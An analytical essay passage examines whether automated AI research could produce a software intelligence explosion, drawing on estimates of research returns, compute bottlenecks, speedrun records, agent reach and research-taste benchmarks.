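Chan and colleagues conclude from Ho and Whitfill's figures that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they stress how limited the data are. They average the central estimates for the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. After full automation, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1.40 − 1.01), or A^0.39, and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

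A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. Random draws cannot produce this, because doubling the draws yields at most twice as many new best ideas. Economists usually find that researchers achieve less together than they would separately, though in principle they could help one another enough to achieve more. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic.

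The high value probably reflects the method rather than AI research. If efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from the data, but not λ or β separately. Even for the US economy, Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data provide only as much information for separating the two as about three independent observations. For computer vision, where they had a single growth rate, their 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6. The method also starts by assuming that λ is as likely to be above 1 as below it, with no upper limit.

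Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio is still about right. If it is, we can use it to tell whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly, because that depends on the difference between λ and β. The next table keeps r at 1.39, the ratio of Chan and colleagues' averages, and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
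| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 23 months | 4,000-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 4.5 years | a billionfold |

The last row uses the λ assumed in *GATE*, which is nearly equal to the λ fitted to chess. Software on fixed hardware may well reach its physical limits before it becomes a billion times as efficient. An r of 1.39 could therefore mean a dramatic acceleration within two years, or one so gradual that it ends before progress is ten times as fast.

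### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli objects to measuring AI research labour as a single quantity. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Kortum's model has the same implication, because everybody draws from the same distribution and only the number of draws matters.

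In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, all of which must be done. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on them. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires the returns on both to be above 1.

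Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year. (These are continuous rates, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year.) The result is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling cost of running freely available models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This measure fits the theory better than training efficiency does, because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a company can run. But it covers only April 2024 to November 2025, whereas the staff figures go back to late 2022.

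Capability returns depend on a Pareto tail in the length of research tasks rather than the quality of ideas. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, and this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates a tail index of 1.31 for task lengths, which implies that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that still needed people. After removing the part of the trend due to more computing power, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The tail index is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and it drops to 0.52 if the tail starts at one hour.

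In 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied all these inputs, both returns were above 1 and an explosion occurred. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

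People always do some of the tasks in the model, so it does not describe full automation. It also omits the computing power that experiments need. Tadepalli reports that including this computing power would raise the growth of research input from 0.86 to 1.15 a year, which would lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

### What tail index would this imply?

If software ideas are draws from a fixed Pareto distribution, β is the tail index α, and α = λ/r.

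| Estimate | r | α if λ = 1 | α if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 1.21 | 0.48 |
| Efficiency, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

If λ is 1, the 1.2 to 1.9 range for r implies a tail index between about 0.5 and 0.8, so the mean draw would be infinite. However, Tadepalli's interval for efficiency corresponds to tail indices from 0.4 to 2.2, so we can't tell from the data whether the mean is finite.

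As with chips, an index of 0.53 is hard to believe for a single series of ideas, because it implies that half of all new best ideas would make language models at least 3.7 times as efficient. If efficiency is instead the product of ten components, the same r requires an index of 5.3 for each component, so each component's distribution has a finite mean.

The search distribution may also improve as knowledge grows. In Buera and Oberfield's model, β equals α × (1 − δ), where δ measures how much existing ideas improve new ones. If δ is 0.5, the 1.2 to 1.9 range for r corresponds to tail indices of about 1.1 to 1.7, which again imply a finite mean. A finite mean rules out unlimited acceleration after automation only if the distribution is fixed, so progress could still accelerate without limit here.

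A distribution that improves over time and a fixed one with a lower tail index fit the same history, but their forecasts can differ. If earlier software ideas caused the improvement, it would continue on fixed hardware. If growing computing power caused it, it would stop once hardware stopped growing.

Chan and colleagues point out that all the estimates come from a period when computing power grew very quickly, so some gains credited to research may be due to larger computers. If larger computers produced a third of the measured efficiency gains, r would fall from 1.26 to 0.84 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 1.26 for language models.

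The share could be much larger. Tadepalli cites a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes that help more at larger scale contributed 2,700-fold. The remaining 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale and amounts to a growth rate of 0.09 a year. Dividing that rate by Tadepalli's 0.86 gives an r of about 0.1.

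This is too pessimistic as a forecast. If hardware stopped growing, developers would keep the scale they had reached and the full benefit of the transformer, and they could still find new ideas that work at that scale. But future progress would be slower than past progress suggests, to the extent that past progress came from scaling up existing ideas.

Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training, so they miss later improvements such as better tools and further training on specific skills. Chan and colleagues add that more capable AI may be worth more than a proportional increase in the number of researchers. I can't tell from these data which set of errors is larger.

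### Experiments as a limit on draws

An idea counts as a draw only once somebody tries it, and trying an idea about AI usually takes computing power. If AI researchers propose a million ideas but have the hardware to test only a thousand, they make a thousand draws. If the number of draws per period stays constant, progress fades, as in Kortum's model when the number of researchers stops growing.

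How much this matters depends on whether more research labour can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which companies raise computing power per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. AI labour can make up for a lack of experiments if the elasticity is above 1, but the scarcer input eventually limits progress if it is below 1.

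Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the latest model became more expensive. When they count such experiments instead of computing power, the elasticity is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

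The two results lead to opposite forecasts. The table gives Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth in the terms used here. In the middle row, computing power receives two-thirds of research spending.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | With fixed Pareto draws and λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 | α below 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 3 | α below 1/3 |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find | impossible |

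Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right, and their data could not settle it. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated another way.

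Ho and Whitfill take the middle case as their baseline. For leading AI companies since late 2022, they estimate continuous growth rates of 1.1 a year for software efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff. They give computing a weight of 0.67, its approximate share of research spending:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This estimate is already slightly below 1, and it applies when computing power and staff grow together. If only AI labour grows, just a third of the research input increases, so r must be divided by three. That gives 0.32 for AI companies and lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Both values are below 1, so on these figures a software intelligence explosion would not happen.

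One reply is that a bottleneck still leaves room for a large acceleration. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit a year's progress into 12 days. But this ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity, σ. If researchers and experiments have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which falls from about 30 at σ = 0.83 to 2 at σ = 0.5 and 1 (no speed-up) at σ = 0.

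Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs then double, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, no matter how poorly one input substitutes for the other. Whitfill and Wu's second version rules this out by assuming that experiments have to keep up with the latest model. An algorithm that lets experiments use less compute also lets a company train a better model on the same hardware, and new ideas then have to work on that model.

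Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind speeds up progress but does not change the condition for an explosion. The condition would change only if AI kept getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and could plausibly get better at it.

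Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of past data will add little. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful ideas they find. They also propose testing whether ideas that work in small models still work in large ones, which is expensive because it eventually requires a training run as large as those of the leading companies.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers possible shortages of computing power for running AI researchers and training new models, as well as for experiments.

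AI could relax all these limits by improving hardware as well as software. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for transistors corresponds to an r of about 5, far above any estimate for AI software. Chan and colleagues note that in a model of linked research sectors by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fast enough automation of software and hardware research could cause explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The hardware route would be slower, since companies can use better software almost immediately but need years to manufacture new chips and build data centres for them.

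## 2023-2026: how individual AI improvements are found and how large they are

Estimates of r treat AI software as one smoothly rising quantity, but Kortum's model also makes predictions about individual improvements. In the model, new best ideas become rarer but not smaller, each replaces the one before, and everyone draws from the same distribution. By 2026 there were enough records of individual improvements to check these predictions roughly.

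### Do improvements get smaller?

With a Pareto tail, the tenth new best idea beats the ninth by the same percentage, on average, as the second beats the first. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) examines how the size of improvements changes from record to record. It uses 1,731 world records in speedrunning (finishing a video game as fast as possible) and 1,552 improvements on the best results in 435 machine-learning benchmarks (standard tests of AI programs).

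On a logarithmic scale, the size of the nth improvement falls roughly as n^(−0.93) for speedruns and n^(−0.57) for benchmarks, so the tenth improvement on a benchmark is about a quarter the size of the first.

Erdil and Sevilla show that an exponent of −1 fits repeated draws from one particular distribution. The exponents for other distributions can be derived from how fast the best draw rises as the number of draws grows. K draws produce about ln K new bests. The best of K draws from a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α grows as K^(1/α), so after n new bests it is about e^(n/α).

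| Search distribution | Best draw after n new bests rises like | Exponent for the size of improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | e^(n/α) | 0 |
| Lognormal | e^(c√n) | −0.5 |
| Exponential | n | −1 |
| Normal | √n | −1 |

The 95 percent interval for benchmarks, −0.69 to −0.46, fits a lognormal tail. The interval for speedruns, −1.01 to −0.86, fits an exponential or normal tail. Neither interval is near 0, which at face value counts against a Pareto tail.

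Erdil and Sevilla doubt that search models explain much. If people made attempts at a constant rate, the wait for the next record would grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time, but the actual waits were constant or grew slowly. We can explain this by assuming that attempts became more frequent, but a theory that lets us choose both the tail and the number of draws can fit any series of records. This objection applies to the timing of records but not to their size, because taking draws faster doesn't change how much the tenth record improves on the ninth.

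The sizes of improvements are also hard to interpret because the distribution that attempts are drawn from can change. Every speedrunning category in the data has at least 50 records, and setting 50 records with a fixed distribution would take more than 10^21 independent attempts. The distribution must have shifted as players learned better routes and techniques. Most benchmarks have only a handful of records, which a few hundred draws from a fixed distribution could produce, but researchers probably set many of them by using larger models and more data. The benchmark data also can't show whether improvements shrink as a power of n or exponentially. Exponential shrinking would mean that scores approach a limit.

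The scatter around the trend looks like what random search would produce. The logarithm of an improvement's size has a standard deviation of about 1.1 for benchmarks, compared with about 1.3 for independent draws. Roughly one improvement in 50 is more than seven times as large as the trend predicts.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

AI developers have a speedrun of their own. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. According to Cunningham and Shetty, 77 records between May 2024 and April 2026 brought the time down from 45 minutes to 1.4, a 32-fold gain. They give the size of several improvements:

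| Change | Cut in training time |
|---|---|
| A bundle of known techniques | 32% |
| FlexAttention, imported from another project | 30% |
| Muon, a new method of adjusting the model during training | 21% |
| Extra connections between layers, an idea from computer vision | 8% |
| A newer version of the PyTorch software library | 8% |
| Faster library calls, contributed with AI | about 1.2% |
| Two processor operations merged into one, contributed with AI | about 0.9% |

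A 32-fold gain is five doublings. The three largest changes account for 1.4 of them, and the other 74 records cut the time by about 3 percent each.

These sizes are too uneven for a single Pareto distribution of steps. Matching the average step requires a tail index of about 22, and with that index only about 1 percent of such competitions would have three or more steps as large as Muon's. Either the tail is thicker at the top than this index implies, or the typical step has shrunk. More than half of the progress, measured in doublings, had come by November 2024, which suggests shrinking steps, but effort may also have changed. These few examples were picked because they are interesting, so they can't show which explanation is right.

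### A few innovations account for most of the gain

Progress in language models as a whole looks even more concentrated. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gain came from innovations that help more at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on their results, names two: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against training data. By comparison, mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the model at a time, roughly doubled efficiency, and five other well-known changes together improved it less than 1.5-fold.

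*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the computing needed to train a small model by a factor of about 3.5. In large models, the transformer alone cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50. Josephson guesses that such innovations, mainly the transformer and its derivatives, account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain.

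A few huge gains among many small ones is consistent with a Pareto distribution with a low tail index. But in Kortum's model an idea's productivity is fixed when it is drawn, while the transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew for years afterwards because computing power grew. If the transformer was 10 times as efficient as its predecessor in small models and is 100 times as efficient in today's, efficiency rose tenfold without a new draw. A tail index fitted to these gains would therefore partly measure hardware growth.

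*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that AI companies frequently find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times and "every once in a while" about 10 times. If the tail of the distribution is Pareto with an index of 1, one in five gains of at least 2 times is also at least 10 times. With an index of 2, it is one in 25. Amodei gives no counts, so we can't tell which index is closer, or whether a lognormal distribution would fit as well.

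None of this evidence shows that the sizes of AI improvements have a Pareto tail. The speedrunning and benchmark records suggest thinner tails, and the concentrated gains in language models have another explanation.

### Replacing and stacking

In the simplest search model, each new best idea replaces the previous one, but a training program can use both a better optimiser and a faster data loader.

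In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an experiment called autoresearch. Cunningham and Shetty report that an AI agent spent about two days changing the training code of a small language model, testing each change in a run of about five minutes. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy found that the gains from these changes added up, and together they cut training time by about 11 percent.

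A single search would not produce this result. By the record rule, 700 draws from one distribution produce about seven new bests, or fewer if someone has already searched it, as Karpathy had.

The run fits the Pareto model better if the program has many components, each searched separately. By the same rule, a success rate of one in 35 means that the typical component had already had about 35 draws. Each kept change improved the program by about 0.5 percent, which implies a tail index of roughly 180 for the ideas the agent tried. Overall returns could still be large, but an r of 1.26, the central estimate for computer vision, would require about 230 such components.

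Some of the gain may be luck, because keeping the best of many noisy results means keeping some that were good by chance. The kept changes included new random seeds, which alter the random numbers in a training run but not the method.

Stacking also changes the explanation for diminishing returns. If there were an endless supply of changes like these 20, every 700 further tests would add another 11 percent. Research productivity would never fall, and β would be zero, as in Romer's 1990 model. For returns to diminish, the supply must run down. The table compares three ways this could happen, all of which match the first 700 tests.

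| Supply of improvements | Changes kept in the next 700 tests | Total gain after 7,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Endless, all of the same size | 20 | 184% |
| Pareto draws for 100 components, each with 32 earlier draws | 16.5 | 83% |
| Only 40 within the agent's reach, half of the remainder found each time | 10 | 23% |

One run of 700 tests can't distinguish these, but a second one from the improved program would already help.

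Ceilings are another possible cause. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that fitting software to particular hardware can't give endless exponential gains, because a processor can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time, though new hardware creates new work of the same kind. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, from $43,000 to $73. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, fitting the software to the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. These factors multiply, as the many-component model assumes, but on this view at least one of them, the fit of software to hardware, can't keep growing on fixed hardware.

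As with Stockfish, people may also test their most promising ideas first, and fitting a search model would then wrongly attribute the effect of that order to the shape of the tail.

### The apple-picking model

In Kortum's model, all researchers draw from the same distribution. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, an AI agent can reach only some of the improvements that people can, but it finds those faster or more cheaply.

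Let q be the share of all improvements within the agent's reach. Let H and M be the search effort of people and machines so far, each multiplied by the rate at which they find improvements. Then

share of improvements still unfound = q × e^(−H − M) + (1 − q) × e^(−H)

The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second those that only people can find. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for q.) If people have already put in one unit of effort, the equation gives:

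| Agent's search effort (M) | Still unfound, reach 50% | Still unfound, reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 25.2% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 7.9% |
| Unlimited | 18.4% | 7.4% |

The agent progresses quickly and then stalls. If its reach is 50 percent, even unlimited agent effort is equivalent to at most 0.69 units of human effort. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents working on well-studied problems in March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work, and that running the same agent a second time doesn't double this value.

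A company should therefore use agents first and people afterwards. If an agent can find half of the improvements, at a tenth of the cost, it should do all the work until it has found eight-ninths of that half. All spending should then go to people, who make progress at the same percentage rate as before but from a better starting point.

A stronger model can find improvements that weaker ones cannot, so each new generation brings another burst of progress. Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look fairly smooth, because companies release models often and each human discovery can open up new work for agents.

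In the Pareto model, once the number of draws is large, each further tenfold increase raises A by a constant factor, whereas more effort by the same agent in the apple-picking model soon adds almost nothing.

The two models also differ in what one has to know to predict the next improvement. For example, two programs might each have half of their improvements still unfound. People worked on the first, leaving half of the easy improvements and half of the hard ones. An agent with a reach of 50 percent worked on the second and found all the easy ones. The same agent could still find a quarter of all improvements in the first program but none in the second.

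In Kortum's model, two programs with the same efficiency have the same prospects, because the value of each design is independent of all others. Cunningham and Shetty call such a landscape degenerate. In most real problems, similar designs have similar values, so a program's prospects also depend on whether somebody has already found the best of the designs similar to it.

They also sketch a version in which the agent's reach grows with the total number of improvements found. Progress then sustains itself if a small extension of reach uncovers enough improvements to extend the next model's reach by a larger amount. Acceleration therefore depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the current model's reach, which a tail index estimated from human discoveries would not measure.

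### How far agents reach

Much of the evidence behind the model dates from early 2026, when AI contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun were small and routine. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* has since tested 18 AI models in 153 autonomous runs on a version of the speedrun focused on optimisers, the methods that adjust a model during training. GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent of the gap to the human record, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 percent, Opus 5 closed 54 percent and Fable 5 closed 82 percent.

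This supports the idea that reach differs between models and has grown. The evidence for stalling is weaker. By Prime Intellect's scores, Fable 5 had closed about 41 percent of the gap after one day and doubled that over the next week or so. Its progress slowed, but progress in a Pareto search would slow too. The runs also lasted from about half a day to almost nine days, so some of the difference between models may come from the number of draws.

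Agents may also propose different ideas from people. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities in the ideas they stated. This suggests that people and AI draw ideas from different distributions. It doesn't show which distribution is better, since an idea that nobody published may still be good.

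Cunningham and Shetty note that the apple-picking model leaves out scarce computing power for experiments, the ability to direct a search towards promising places, and the help that AI gives to people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot study of that help. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training script using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. An agent that stalls when working alone can therefore still increase the number of draws that people take.

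### Choosing better experiments

If computing power limits the number of experiments, researchers can still make progress faster by choosing better ones, an ability AI researchers call research taste. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 to forecast AI progress, multiplies the number of experiments by taste to get research effort. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

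Taste fits easily into the Pareto model. Suppose a researcher thinks of T ideas, correctly identifies the best one and tests only that. For high values of x,

chance that the tested idea exceeds x ≈ T × x^(−α) = (x / T^(1/α))^(−α)

The middle expression describes T draws made with the resources of one. The last describes a single draw from a distribution in which every idea is T^(1/α) times as good. For a Pareto tail, the two are equivalent. A taste of T = 2.3 makes each tested idea 52 percent better if α is 2 and 18 percent better if α is 5.

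A researcher who picks the better of two ideas with probability p gets the equivalent of about 2p draws per test, from 1 for a coin flip to 2 for perfect judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had Fable 5 choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. If those rates also held for picking out exceptional ideas, Fable 5's judgement would be worth 1.2 draws per test and a human researcher's 1.54. That assumption is very uncertain, because the benchmark measures agreement with people's preferences and nobody ran the proposed experiments.

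*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight AI research tasks. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one processor. A researcher who matches the best expert's score in half the computing time has a research taste of 2 on the paper's measure.

Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Taste on this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Final scores doubled about every 15 months throughout.

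In a Pareto search with tail index α, the score's doubling time should be α times the doubling time of taste. The figures would imply a tail index of about 1 before December 2025 and about 5 afterwards, so no single index fits. This is only a loose test, because the index depends on how the score is scaled. Jaffe and Sherburn scale each score so that a weak baseline counts as 0 and the best expert as 1, and a different scale would give a different index.

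They also found that results are partly predictable. They had AI models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. In Kortum's model, earlier results would not help predict the next one. In practice, similar experiments have similar results, which makes it possible to have research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are likely to work.

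It is less clear whether taste extends to new kinds of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have called for one. The tasks also gave quick and reliable feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the taste of the two models they tested fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

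### Taste and acceleration

Taste offers a way around the shortage of experiments. Suppose hardware allows a fixed number of tests per month, and AI's taste rises as A^m, so that it doubles m times whenever software efficiency doubles. With Pareto draws,

growth rate of A = constant × A^(m − α)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than the tail index α, so α no longer has to be below 1. For example, if m is 2 and α is 1.5, progress accelerates even if the number of tests doesn't grow.

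The AI Futures Model contains the same condition, with β in place of α, for a "taste-only singularity". When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast taste improves into that model, the probability of such a singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend since December 2025 continues and that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as in tests on one processor.

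Taste can't grow without limit in this way unless AI also considers more and more ideas, because even a perfect judge of ten ideas gets at most the equivalent of ten draws from each test.

A test of invention gave much less encouraging results than TasteVal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for the later stages of training. The goal was to match the gain from a method in a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 processor-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score.

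The method may have been beyond the models' reach, as in the apple-picking model. But the comparison is with a paper that succeeded rather than with a typical human attempt, so the models could also have failed by chance. If one human project in 50 finds something as good, two attempts from the same distribution would both fail 96 percent of the time.

Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, so they didn't have to find the idea, but they also fell short because they had trouble implementing it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several poor results. In the search model, a draw reveals an idea's true productivity. In practice, a badly executed test can make a good idea look bad and lead the researcher to discard it.
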